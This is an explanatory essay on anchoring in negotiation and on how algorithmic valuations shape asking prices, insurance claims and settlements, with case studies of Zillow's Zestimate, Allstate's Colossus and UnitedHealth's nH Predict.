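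Orr and Guthrie expected information and experience to weaken anchoring, and found some support for both. The correlation was 0.54 when the opening figure was the only prominent price and 0.38 when the recipient knew something about the opponent's position. It was 0.37 among negotiators with relevant professional experience and 0.51 among novices. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, and the studies differed in other ways, so both differences are uncertain.

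### Is it better to go first?

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, a much larger 2025 meta-analysis by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The correlation between the first offer and the agreement was 0.62, higher than Orr and Guthrie's. People who moved first did 0.42 standard deviations better than people who moved second. According to IMD's *The start of the deal*, this means first movers come out ahead in about 60% of negotiations.

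The second result is doubtful. Petrowsky and colleagues applied several corrections for publication bias, and three of them put the first mover's advantage between −0.13 and 0.10 standard deviations. Even at 0.10, first movers would come out ahead only about 53% of the time. The correlation was still 0.37 or more after correction. A negotiator therefore has good reason to care how high the opening figure is, but much less reason to try to be the one who names it.

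Ambitious offers also have drawbacks. They led to more impasses (negotiations that end without a deal) and left the other side less satisfied, and the evidence for these effects showed few signs of publication bias. The Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* reports an objection from Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School that many earlier studies dropped the impasses before calculating the average price. In the factory example, if a moderate opening leads to a deal 95% of the time at $20 million, and an aggressive one leads to a deal 70% of the time at $21 million, the aggressive opening looks $1 million better when only completed deals are counted. But the seller could get $17 million without a deal, so the expected gain is slightly higher from the moderate opening (0.95 × $3 million = $2.85 million) than from the aggressive one (0.70 × $4 million = $2.80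 million).

Petrowsky and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments, one of which reused the factory sale from 2001. They told 1,052 online participants to buy the factory for no more than $25 million and randomly assigned them a seller's opening offer of $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings led to higher counteroffers, but they also made participants angrier and raised their expectation of an impasse. The other experiment, in which 1,069 people negotiated several issues in the sale of a café, found the same pattern, with a weaker effect on counteroffers.

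This is strong evidence that the size of an opening offer affects the reply. It is weaker evidence about final prices, because participants bargained against a script that rejected anything below its own first offer, and the researchers had to use the last counteroffer in place of a final price. The experiments also complicate the theory behind Galinsky and Mussweiler's remedies. Buyers who saw a higher price reported thinking less about the plant's advantages, whereas Strack and Mussweiler's account predicts they would think about them more. Anger at the seller might explain this, or people may be poor at reporting what influenced them.

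Field data show a similar trade-off. ESMT Berlin (2023) describes an analysis of 26 million eBay negotiations in which prices fell steadily as buyers' first offers fell, while the risk of impasse changed nonlinearly. But the buyers chose their own offers, so the lower prices may partly reflect greater patience among those who opened low.

Opening first can hurt a negotiator when the other side knows more, a disadvantage that *When your anchor sinks your boat* examines. A seller who doesn't realise that the buyer would pay $25 million might ask for $19 million and anchor the negotiation too low. A first offer can also reveal too much. Loschelder, Troetschel and colleagues (2016), in *The Information-Anchoring Model of First Offers*, argue that it has effects besides anchoring that can hurt the person who makes it. *When to Make the First Move*, from the Association for Psychological Science,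 describes an experiment in which MBA students negotiated both the price of a factory and the date of its transfer. If both sides want the same date, a seller who names it first gives the buyer a chance to feign reluctance and demand a lower price in return. Petrowsky and colleagues found that opening first is sometimes a disadvantage, but not on average.

### Exact figures, ranges and extreme openings

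An exact offer can be more persuasive than a round one. An asking price of $21.4 million looks more like the result of a calculation than $21 million does, so the buyer may assume that the seller is well informed and make a counteroffer closer to the asking price. An exact price can also make the seller seem inflexible, and some potential buyers may then decide not to negotiate. Software produces exact figures by default, whether or not they are justified. A program that values a repair at $23,417 may easily be wrong by thousands of dollars, even though the figure looks accurate to the dollar.

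A negotiator can also offer a range, such as "$20 to $22 million". Ames and Mason argue in *Tandem Anchoring* that recipients may treat both ends of the range as clues to the other side's limit, and may feel that an extreme counteroffer would be rude. Some ranges therefore improve the relationship without costing the negotiator money, depending on how wide and how extreme they are. A negotiator's range may work partly because recipients want to be polite, whereas a program's confidence interval, though it looks similar, is meant to show how uncertain the estimate is.

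Researchers disagree about how extreme an opening should be. Orr and Guthrie suggested that negotiators might benefit from positions they "cannot possibly justify", particularly against inexperienced opponents. Oesch and Galinsky cite an experiment in which the best openings lay just outside the bargaining range, close enough that the recipient didn't ignore them. The newer evidence on impasses favours this more cautious approach. Aggressive openings can also make the other side less willing to negotiate again. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) examines this effect, which experiments with a single negotiation leave out.

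A disappointing first offer can make the other side more likely to accept a later one. In a study by Korobkin and Guthrie, students considered a final settlement offer of $12,000 over a faulty car. They were more likely to accept if the seller had first offered $2,000 rather than $10,000, because the low opening had lowered their expectations.

### Automated home valuations

Home sellers often see an automated valuation before they set an asking price. The property website Zillow publishes one, the "Zestimate", for about 104 million American homes. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, studied its effect on homes for sale in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. A good house will have a high Zestimate and a high asking price even if the owner has never looked at Zillow. To separate the Zestimate's effect from the quality of the house, the researchers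 used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and the valuations shifted suddenly while the houses stayed the same.

A Zestimate that was 1% higher before listing raised the asking price by 0.73%. When Fu and colleagues looked only at homes listed within about a month of an algorithm change, where the comparison is most trustworthy, the increase was 0.58%. On a $500,000 house, an algorithm change that adds 5%, or $25,000, to the Zestimate would raise the asking price by roughly $14,500 to $18,300.

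Buyers responded much less. At a given asking price, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08%, so the same 5% error would add about $2,000. This excludes any effect the Zestimate has on the buyer through the asking price. Yu (2020) also found that sale prices respond to shifts in the valuation, using data on 120,482 sales around Philadelphia.

Sellers may have been right to give the number as much weight as they did. In 2022, Zillow reported a median error of 6.9% for homes that were not on the market. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 10%. By the formula for the warranted weight, an owner whose unaided estimate has a standard deviation of about 17% should give the Zestimate a weight of 0.73, and an owner at about 12% should give it 0.58. Many owners who haven't sold a house for twenty years could be that inaccurate. An owner with a good local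 agent should probably rely on the Zestimate less.

For homes on the market, Zillow reported a median error of 1.9%. Much of the improvement over unlisted homes probably comes from the seller's asking price, which the algorithm takes into account once a home is listed. In Pittsburgh, according to figures from Fu and colleagues, the average Zestimate rose from about $223,000 before listing to $249,000 afterwards, close to the average asking price of $253,000. Some of the rise may reflect new details in the listing. A buyer who sees an asking price and a Zestimate side by side might take their agreement as confirmation, even though the seller had already consulted the Zestimate and the algorithm then adjusted it toward the asking price.

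Such a loop could in principle make an error persist, as in the example of the sentencing program that learns from the sentences it has influenced. Fu and colleagues found that errors in the housing market faded instead. Each step passed on only part of the error, and the algorithm averages over many comparable homes. They compared neighbourhoods that had random price shocks in different directions at the start of the pandemic and found that the gaps closed within months.

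Errors can still hurt an individual seller. *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* finds that owners with inflated Zestimates ask too much, later cut the price by 2%, and wait three days longer to sell on average. They are also more likely to withdraw the home from sale. Those who do sell get more than owners of similar houses with undervalued Zestimates, so the anchor seems to help them if they find a buyer. NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate* is more favourable overall. It estimates that the valuations raise sellers' profits by 4.36%, because owners who are less uncertain about a home's value can hold out for a better offer. It also estimates that the relative gains are larger in poor neighbourhoods, even though the valuations are less accurate there.

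### AI estimates in insurance claims

Unlike Zillow, which doesn't take sides between buyer and seller, the policyholder's contractor and the insurer each have an interest in the estimates they may use AI to produce for an insurance claim. In *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?* (Jergler, 2026), Joe Ledbetter, a developer at the claims app Encircle, says that the use of AI by both sides is bringing their figures closer together and that contractors' data are 90% more accurate than before. Nuha Hashem, co-founder of Cozmo AI, blames the many manual steps in a traditional claim for some of the gap between estimates. These statements all come from staff of companies that sell technology for this work. Closer estimates would probably speed up settlements, but the two sides could also converge on the wrong amount.

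Timothy Wieneke, who runs a property claims business, built a tool that produced estimates in about 30 seconds and that he says was 90% to 95% accurate on roofs. He also found that, with the right prompts, he could make an AI halve or triple the estimate for the same work. An honest estimate of $20,000 could become $10,000 from the insurer and $60,000 from the contractor, and both printouts might look equally professional. If the two sides split the difference, they would settle at $35,000, which is $15,000 too much. Splitting the difference favors whoever exaggerates more, in this case the contractor, whose figure is $40,000 too high while the insurer's is only $10,000 too low.

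### AI-assisted demands in injury lawsuits

Lawyers for injured people are also using data to decide how much to demand. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements*, reports that some firms test their arguments on as many as 1,200 online mock jurors and use AI to analyse both sides' cases. Those who say this is raising settlements are mostly insurers and defence lawyers. The main evidence from the plaintiffs' side is *JuryBall*, a $200 book by three trial lawyers who recommend the method. They describe a case in which a defendant offered a victim of child sexual abuse $15 million. The mock jury results suggested that even an unfavourable verdict would bring at least $77 million, and the real jury awarded $485 million. Lawyers promoting a technique have every reason to choose a case like this, and the verdict doesn't show what they would have won without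 the data.

The case does illustrate how a model's number might help a negotiator resist an anchor. The $15 million offer was a large anchor, and a lawyer with no other figure in mind might have countered too close to it. The $77 million forecast gave the lawyers a target of their own, and having such a target helped negotiators in Galinsky and Mussweiler's third experiment. A second number that offsets the first is called a *counter-anchor*. It helps only if it is reasonably accurate, because a firm that trusts an inflated forecast may reject a good offer and lose at trial.

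Mock jurors respond readily to what a lawyer requests. In a study that Orr and Guthrie describe, the average award for the same leg injury was $90,333 when the lawyer asked for $100,000 and $421,538 when the lawyer asked for $700,000, an increase of 55 cents for each extra dollar requested. The Arizona recordings suggest that real juries are more sceptical, so a law firm that tests its demand on mock jurors may overestimate what a high figure will achieve.

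An inflated demand can also affect the outcome after talks fail. In an experiment on inadmissible settlement offers, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski told some trial judges that the plaintiff in a road accident case had demanded $10 million. Those judges awarded $2.21 million on average, while judges who knew only that the plaintiff wanted a lot of money awarded $808,000. The medians were closer, at $1 million and $700,000. A demand drafted by AI would presumably have the same effect.

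### When two programs agree

If the contractor's and the insurer's programs use the same price lists or miss the same kinds of damage, their estimates will be closer together but less useful as a check on each other. Suppose each program's errors average zero with a standard deviation of $3,000, and the parties settle halfway between the two figures. The table shows the results for different correlations between the errors.

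| Correlation of errors | Standard deviation of the gap between estimates | Standard deviation of the settlement's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,200 | $2,100 |
| 0.5 | $3,000 | $2,600 |
| 0.9 | $1,300 | $2,900 |

As the correlation between the errors of the two sides' programs rises from 0 to 0.9, the sides' disagreement falls by more than two thirds, but the settlement becomes less accurate. If both sides use the same program, the disagreement disappears and the settlement contains the program's whole error. Neither side has out-negotiated the other, and both may miss the error.

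The parties can detect a shared error only by checking the estimates against something else, such as the final repair bill. Mark Garrett of the research company J.D. Power told Jergler that a body shop may take a car apart and find damage that the AI estimate missed. The insurer may then need five or six days to respond, so the customer waits longer for the car. But the shop has found the mistake before the claim is closed.

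## What did disputes over claims software show about adjusters?

Since the 1990s, many insurers have used software to put a price on claimants' pain. Unlike an estimate of car damage, which a repair bill can prove wrong, a price for six months of back pain can't be checked against a later bill. Investigations and lawsuits have revealed a good deal about how these programs compute a payment and how staff are supposed to use it. They also raise a possibility that most laboratory experiments leave out, which is that an adjuster may settle close to the computed figure to avoid trouble with a manager, rather than because the figure changed the adjuster's opinion of the claim.

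### From an injury to a dollar figure

The best-documented program is Colossus, which the American car insurer Allstate licensed from Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC). State regulators examined Allstate's use of it in 2009 and 2010. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) reproduces their agreement with the company, which describes how the program works.

The adjuster first reads the medical records and chooses the matching injuries from about 600 profiles. The program prompts the adjuster for details of treatment, results and prognosis, and flags inconsistencies. It then applies about 10,000 rules to assign the injury "trauma severity points", from zero to hundreds of thousands for the most serious injuries. A curve converts the points into a dollar range for *general damages*, which compensate for pain and suffering.

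The program does not assess the rest of the claim. The adjuster types in the *special damages* (medical bills, lost wages and other expenses), the claimant's share of the blame for the accident, and any offsets to subtract. Taking a single figure in place of the range, the calculation is roughly

recommended payment = (general damages + special damages) × (1 − claimant's share of blame) − offsets

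Suppose the curve turns a neck injury's points into $10,000, the bills and lost wages come to $6,000, the claimant was 20% to blame, and there is a $1,000 offset. The recommended payment is (10,000 + 6,000) × 0.8 − 1,000, or $11,800.

Adjusters use their judgment to decide which injuries to include and what share of the blame to assign. An adjuster who overlooks a damaged nerve will get too low a figure, and a careful reading of the records can correct it. But the insurer sets the curve, and adjusters can't change it by reading the records more carefully.

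### Tuning

*Tuning* is when an insurer sets the benchmark values that claims software uses to compute recommended payments. In Colossus, the insurer changes how many dollars a given number of severity points is worth. If it lowers those dollar values by 20%, the general damages for the neck injury fall to $8,000 and the recommended payment falls to $10,200. Every other claimant in the region with the same injury also loses $2,000 in general damages, before any reduction for blame. An adjuster could check each injury code against the records and not detect the change.

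Allstate divided the country into 119 regions for tuning Colossus, with at least one in each state, and generally split a region when similar claims settled for amounts more than 10% apart. It reviewed the curves every 12 to 18 months. The official purpose was to keep recommendations in line with recent settlements. That is reasonable if those settlements reflect what injuries are worth, but adjusters had reached many of them after seeing Colossus's recommendation.

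The 2010 agreement set out a procedure for later tuning, based mainly on the *payment rate*, the total paid on a group of claims divided by the total the program recommended. Allstate would aim for a rate of 1.00 and generally adjust the curve if the rate fell below 0.98 or rose above 1.02. For example, if Allstate had paid $10.5 million on claims for which Colossus recommended $10 million, the rate would be 1.05 and Allstate would normally raise the curve.

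This procedure corrects the program only if adjusters are willing to depart from it. Let V be the average amount they would pay without the software, C the average recommendation, and w the weight they give the recommendation. The average payment is then (1 − w)V + wC, and dividing by C gives

payment rate = w + (1 − w) × V/C

When w is 1, the payment rate is exactly 1.00 no matter how low the recommendations are. The table shows how far recommendations could fall below V before the rate passed 1.02.

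| Weight adjusters give the recommendation | Largest shortfall that leaves the rate at or below 1.02 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 29% |

As a second safeguard, the agreement sets a goal that no more than half of payments should exceed the recommendation. If most adjusters pay even slightly more than the program recommends, they will exceed this limit and reveal that the recommendations are too low. But the agreement names only the payment rate as a trigger for changing the curve, and payments of exactly the recommended amount don't count toward the limit.

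The procedure also discards some of the most informative cases. It drops payments that, relative to the recommendation, are more than three standard deviations from the median, and flags others for possible removal if they are at least 50% above or below the recommendation. Staff may remove a flagged claim only if something the program doesn't consider significantly influenced the payment. This rule is sensible, because a payment inflated by a dispute over blame is weak evidence about the injury. But someone has to decide whether an adjuster paid double the recommendation because the case was unusual or because the program undervalued it.

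### The 2010 settlement

The examination of Allstate took 18 months, according to the trade publication Claims Journal, and ended with the company agreeing to pay $10 million to 45 states. Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York led it for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Examiners reviewed over a million pages of documents, interviewed more than 40 current and former claims employees, and collected data on nearly two million injury claims.

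Regulators found that Allstate had been inconsistent in overseeing how its claims software was tuned. Steven Nachman, a New York regulator, told CLM, an association for claims professionals, that regional managers had too much discretion over the tuning. Some had entered unnecessary data while leaving out important data such as jury verdicts. Verdicts matter because they provide claim values from outside the insurer's own settlements.

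The regulators "did not identify institutional issues involving underpayment of claims". James Wrynn, New York's insurance superintendent, went further, saying they had found no systemic underpayment. The regulators had planned a third phase to read individual claim files but decided it was unnecessary, so the order makes no finding about whether Allstate paid any particular claim correctly. Electronic records can show that payments match recommendations, or that one region pays less than another, but someone has to read the file to learn whether a claimant with a particular injury deserved more.

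All of the $10 million went to states rather than claimants. Each of the four lead states received $50,000 for its expenses. The participating states shared the remaining $9.8 million in proportion to Allstate's premiums, to train examiners to monitor claims software. Nachman told Hemenway, a trade journalist, that Colossus had been a "black box to regulators". Some of the money may not have paid for training, since states that could not earmark it would put it into their insurance departments' general funds.

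Allstate admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to follow the new tuning procedure, audit its own compliance, accept yearly reviews and tell claimants that it might use Colossus. The agreement expired at the end of 2015.

Two of its terms bar Allstate from requiring adjusters to settle "based solely on the value recommended by the Colossus software program" and from giving them incentives for settling claims "above or below" that value. Claims Journal reported the second term differently, as a ban on rewarding adjusters for settling "at or near" the recommended value.

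A bonus for paying less than Colossus recommends would clearly break the rule as written, but read literally, the rule allows a bonus for matching the recommendation exactly, which would give adjusters a strong reason to follow the program. The ban on requiring settlements "based solely" on the recommendation is also narrow, because an adjuster who considers other evidence but then has to stay close to the figure isn't relying on it solely.

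### How adjusters were supposed to use the figure

Allstate adjusters negotiated settlements rather than simply paying what Colossus recommended. After an adjuster had investigated and evaluated a claim, an evaluation consultant, who was a more experienced employee, reviewed the file and set an "evaluation range" in consultation with the adjuster. The adjuster then negotiated within that range unless new information justified a different value. Allstate used Colossus for about half of its car injury claims and settled more than 90% of those within the evaluation range.

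The 90% figure shows that adjusters seldom settled outside the consultant's range, but not how much Colossus influenced that range. The consultant could in principle have set it well above or below the program's recommendation. Measuring the program's influence would require knowing the gap between the recommendation and the range in each case, and having some idea of what the consultant would have chosen without the program.

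The regulators found no evidence that adjusters or consultants had to settle within a certain amount of Colossus's value. But under the agreement, both "will consider" the value when they evaluate a claim. A consultant's review is therefore a weaker check than it appears, because the adjuster and the consultant have seen the same number and may agree for that reason.

The regulators also examined documents from *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation* and *Cazares v. Allstate*, two lawsuits in Miller County, Arkansas. Both concerned Allstate's use of Colossus for customers injured by drivers with too little insurance or none. These customers were claiming on their own policies, so Allstate had greater obligations to them than to a stranger injured by one of its customers.

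### Savings or consistency?

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that had criticised Allstate's use of Colossus since 2007, thought the regulators had been too lenient. In *Some Auto Insurers May Be Underpaying Bodily Injury Claims*, the group objects that some insurers tune these programs to produce savings and then reward adjusters for settling at or near the recommended range. It cites CSC sales literature that promised an immediate reduction of up to 20% in the size of injury claims. It also quotes a book on Allstate, according to which an insurer that wants more savings changes the benchmark values until it gets them.

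The federation accuses the regulators of ignoring evidence that Allstate, advised by the consulting firm McKinsey, had set out to turn claims handling into a source of profit. It also objects to the examination's secrecy, because the agreement keeps the underlying documents confidential and requires the other states to return their copies to Illinois. It asks why Allstate needed an elaborate new tuning procedure if, as the order states, the examiners had found "no evidence of improprieties" in tuning. One possible answer, the federation suggests, is that Allstate had already improved its practices before the examination began.

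Insurers reply that the software makes claims handling more consistent. Ed Charlton, a vice president at CSC, told CLM that Colossus makes evaluations less subjective. Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, said there was no convincing evidence from the examination that Allstate used Colossus to make systematically low offers. Nachman agreed that insurers have every right to seek uniform claims handling, and according to the order, software can bring "increased objectivity and efficiency".

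Consistency is a real benefit here, as it is in sentencing, but it only reduces variation in payments, and the federation's complaint is about their level. A program can give every claimant with a broken wrist the same amount and still underpay them all by 20%. Claimants who would otherwise have had an unusually tough adjuster might even gain, while most others would lose.

The sales literature doesn't establish what level of payment was fair either. Allstate began redesigning its claims process in 1993 because its injury payments were growing faster than inflation, medical prices and its competitors' payments. A 20% cut might have brought payments closer to a fair amount if Allstate had been overpaying, but it would have led to underpayment if Allstate had been paying fairly. The advertisement is good evidence that CSC sold Colossus as a way to pay less, but weaker evidence of what any claimant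 deserved.

The federation says several insurers have agreed to large settlements over such programs and that a jury made a very large award against one of them, Farmers. A company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the settlements don't establish that the allegations were true.

The federation recommends that claimants ask the insurer for the program's range and refuse anything below the top of it. If the range is $8,000 to $10,000, the claimant should hold out for at least $10,000. That advice would help a claimant with an $8,000 offer, but it also makes the program's figure the claimant's starting point. The federation warns that even the top of the range can be too low and suggests considering a higher counter-offer.

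### nH Predict and the length of a stay

A more recent dispute concerns nursing care under Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme for people over 65. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, uses its subsidiary naviHealth to manage members' care after they leave hospital. For members in skilled nursing facilities, naviHealth uses nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with similar past patients and forecasts, among other things, how many days the patient will stay.

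In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressured medical staff to cut off payments "in lockstep" with the program's calculations, as summarised in KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*. According to STAT's own summary of its investigation, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the overall target was to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who didn't stick closely to the projections risked being fired. UnitedHealth had told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide.

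If a coordinator's patients have projected stays totaling 1,000 days, a 1% target allows a total difference of only 10 days. One patient with a slow-healing hip who needs ten extra days would use up the whole allowance. The coordinator could then allow another patient extra time only if other patients recovered sooner than expected or the coordinator was stricter with them.

Colossus's payment rate measures almost the same thing, the ratio of the actual outcome to the program's prediction. When that ratio departed from 1, Allstate would adjust the software under the 2010 agreement, whereas naviHealth, in STAT's account, pressured its employees to change the stays.

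The families of several patients have sued. Their lawyers, Riebel, Asp and colleagues (2026), allege in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* that UnitedHealth used the forecasts to decide coverage and disciplined or fired employees who deviated from them. The lawyers describe patients whose coverage ended after 8 to 19 days, although their doctors considered further care necessary.

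UnitedHealth Group denies this. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that naviHealth divides the work between about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, and about 122 physicians. A coordinator may approve care but not deny it. Doubtful cases go to a physician, who reviews the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict". Two naviHealth managers have supported this account in sworn statements.

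A forecast could affect physicians' decisions even if they never look at it. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care, although they make the final choice of date using clinical judgment. Coverage can end only after a review. Suppose that each review has a 10% chance of ending in a mistaken denial, independently of the others. The risk is then 10% for a patient reviewed once during a stay and about 27% (1 − 0.9³) for a patient reviewed three times. A forecast that made coordinators review patients earlier and more often could therefore increase denials without influencing anyone's opinion about a patient, which would be a third effect, separate from anchoring and pressure.

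### What the denial figures show

Riebel and colleagues cite a 2024 Senate report in which UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The company began using naviHealth and nH Predict for its Medicare Advantage members in July 2019. The software arrived together with a new company, new staff and new procedures, any of which could also have increased denials. UnitedHealth points out that the Senate report covers several other tools, including one for automatic authorisation. According to the company's sworn evidence, nH Predict isn't used for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals.

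The lawyers also allege that more than 80% of the denials of prior authorisation that patients appealed were reversed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that posts circulating online in September 2026 described an AI with a 90% error rate. The reversal rate covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't measure how often the insurer was wrong overall. If 1,000 patients are denied care, 50 appeal and 40 win, the insurer has lost 80% of the appeals, but only 4% of its denials are known to be wrong. The 950 denials that nobody appealed may include many mistakes, or very few, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The reversals also concern the insurer's decisions rather than the AI's forecasts. Measuring the forecast's error would require comparing the predicted stay with the time the patient needed, which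 is hard to observe once coverage has ended.

### The lawsuit in 2026

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, over whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions.

A court could rule for UnitedHealth without finding that its reviewers judged independently. The families would have a strong case if a program issued the denials and a physician merely signed them. But if a physician read the whole file and was influenced by a forecast of 14 days, a physician would still have made the decision, and UnitedHealth might have kept its promise.

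The March 2026 *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, including those on what nH Predict was designed to do, the savings in post-acute care it projected from buying naviHealth, and the work of its AI review board. UnitedHealth had objected to producing coordinators' performance measures because coordinators can't deny care. The court still ordered it to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records, going back to November 2017, for coordinators and physicians who make recommendations about post-acute care. The order did not require UnitedHealth to produce the program's source code, data or rules, and it left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

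Magistrate Judge Elkins then gave the families until December 31, 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of other members, and set December 2027 as the deadline for the case to be ready for trial (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have moved, because in September Elkins extended a deadline for expert evidence, asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines, and allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

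In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families object to UnitedHealth's late use of the filed-rate doctrine, a rule that limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. They argue that members paid premiums for a review process they didn't get. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on September 4. No court has yet decided whether the allegations about nH Predict are true.

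### A deduction built into the value of a car

When a car is not worth repairing after an accident, the insurer generally owes the owner its *actual cash value*, roughly what the car would have sold for just before the accident. Valuation software finds similar cars for sale nearby and adjusts their advertised prices for differences in mileage, equipment and condition. Some programs then deduct a percentage on the assumption that buyers usually negotiate a lower price. Progressive's reports called this a "projected sold adjustment", and State Farm's called it a "typical negotiation" adjustment.

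Suppose that three comparable cars are advertised for an average of $21,000 and the program deducts 5%. The owner gets $19,950. The deduction applies to every car in the same way, much as tuning does in Colossus, so an adjuster can check the mileage and the list of options without noticing anything odd about it.

Owners argue in a series of lawsuits that the deduction is arbitrary, because many dealers now advertise a fixed price and don't haggle. Some also allege that the calculation left out cars that had sold for the full advertised price. If half the cars sell at the advertised price and half sell for 6% less, the average discount is 3%, but leaving out the full-price sales would raise it to 6%. Insurers reply that an advertised price is only an opening figure, and that using it unadjusted would overpay owners.

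Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether owners can bring these cases as a class. In *Jama v. State Farm* (2024), the Ninth Circuit allowed a class to challenge the negotiation deduction because it read Washington State's insurance rules as forbidding the practice. Each owner's loss was therefore the amount deducted. The court did not allow a class to challenge deductions for a car's condition, since some of those might be justified. In 2025, the Third, Fourth and Seventh Circuits set aside classes against Progressive in *Drummond*, *Freeman* and *Schroeder*. They reasoned that the policies promised actual cash value rather than a particular method of calculating it, so each owner would have to prove that the final payment was too low.

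The second group of courts is right that a biased step in a calculation doesn't prove that the result was too low in every case. Suppose a car was worth $20,000, but the program missed some wear and put the comparable cars at $21,500. A 5% deduction brings the payment down to $20,425, which is still more than the car was worth. But a biased step does lower the average payment if nothing else offsets it, and an owner who has lost $1,000 will rarely find it worthwhile to sue alone.

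We can learn little about adjusters from these cases, because the owners' argument doesn't depend on what an adjuster thought. An adjuster who simply passes on the program's value also passes on the deduction, and a careful adjuster who gives the value the weight it deserves still passes on part of it. The legal dispute is about whether the number was right, unlike the nH Predict dispute, which is mainly about how much freedom employees had to depart from the program's prediction.

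### Anchoring or pressure?

Suppose an adjuster would value an injury at $14,000 without any software. The program recommends $10,000 and the adjuster pays $12,000, so the weight of advice is 0.5 and the claimant loses $2,000. The adjuster may have read the file with $10,000 in mind and come to believe that the injury is worth $12,000. This is anchoring, unless the program is reliable enough to justify the shift. Or the adjuster may still believe that the injury is worth $14,000, but pay $12,000 because a larger payment would attract an audit, hurt a performance review or need a manager's approval.

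The two can also occur together. Let V now be one adjuster's unaided value, C the recommendation, and w the weight of C in the adjuster's opinion, which is then (1 − w)V + wC. Suppose that the adjuster dislikes paying an amount that seems wrong, and also dislikes departing from C because of the consequences at work. If each discomfort grows with the square of the distance, and the second counts k times as much as the first, the adjuster will choose the payment P that minimises

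(P − opinion)² + k(P − C)²

Setting the slope to zero gives P = (opinion + kC)/(1 + k), and the total weight on the recommendation is therefore

total weight = (w + k)/(1 + k)

An adjuster with w = 0.5 and no pressure has a total weight of 0.5. So does an adjuster with w = 0 and k = 1, whose opinion the number hasn't affected. With w = 0.5 and k = 1, the total weight is 0.75 and the payment in the example falls to $11,000. Records of recommendations and payments can at best reveal the total weight, not how much of it comes from w and how much from k.

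Institutions can create this pressure without a formal rule. If employees have a target, departures from a recommended figure count against them. Audits make departures risky, or at least add paperwork. Limits on an adjuster's authority slow departures down because someone else has to approve them. Allstate's evaluation range was a limit of this kind, although a human consultant set it and could change it. Luo describes the same pressure on Chinese judges who must explain a departure to the court's leadership.

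The distinction affects what a company or regulator should do. Removing a target would let an adjuster who privately disagrees with the program choose a different number, but it wouldn't help one who has come to agree with it. Changing how or when adjusters see the program's number might reduce anchoring, but an adjuster who could be fired for missing a 1% target will still try to meet it.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

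The most direct test is to ask employees for a confidential valuation that has no consequences for them, as well as an official one. If the adjuster in the example privately says $12,000, the software's number has affected their opinion. If they say $14,000, the pressure affects only the payment. The table lists this and two other comparisons.

| Comparison | If the number changes opinions | If the institution applies pressure |
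|---|---|---|
| Confidential and official valuations of the same case | The two agree | The official one is closer to the number |
| Decisions before and after the company drops a target, with the number still on the screen | Little change | Decisions move away from the number |
| Decisions before and after a manager widens the permitted range | Little change | Decisions that were bunched at the old limit spread out |

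The reports from naviHealth's staff fit the right-hand column. STAT's sources complained that technology was overriding their medical discretion, especially when patients obviously still needed care. If that account is accurate, the forecast had not changed these employees' opinions, but they felt unable to act on those opinions. However, a coordinator whom the forecast had persuaded would have no reason to complain, so whistleblowers' reports are much more likely to reveal pressure than anchoring.

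UnitedHealth's sworn statements have a similar limit, because a physician can sincerely report not relying on a forecast and still be influenced by it, much as most participants in the dice experiment were. The statements are better evidence about procedure, such as who has the authority to deny care, than about what affects a physician's judgment. It would help to know whether physicians can see the forecast, or the review dates derived from it, when they decide.

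The Allstate data could have supported a strong test of the total effect. By 2010, the company had reviewed the curve in every region at least ten times. Whenever it changed a curve, similar claims would have received different recommendations just before and after the change. Researchers could have measured how far payments followed, as Fu and colleagues did with changes to Zillow's algorithm. They would have had to account for any existing trend in payments, because Allstate changed the curves in response to recent settlements. Confidential valuations from some adjusters would then have separated the software's effect on their opinions from the pressure to follow its recommendations. The order mentions no such analysis, and the examination's materials are confidential.

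None of the three disputes has yet produced a public record of what reviewers thought a case was worth before they saw the software's figure. The Allstate order describes the program and the company's procedures in detail but contains no review of individual files. The total-loss suits are about how the software calculates its figure. The court filings on nH Predict consist mostly of allegations and sworn denials. The 1% target comes from journalists' reporting, which no court has tested.

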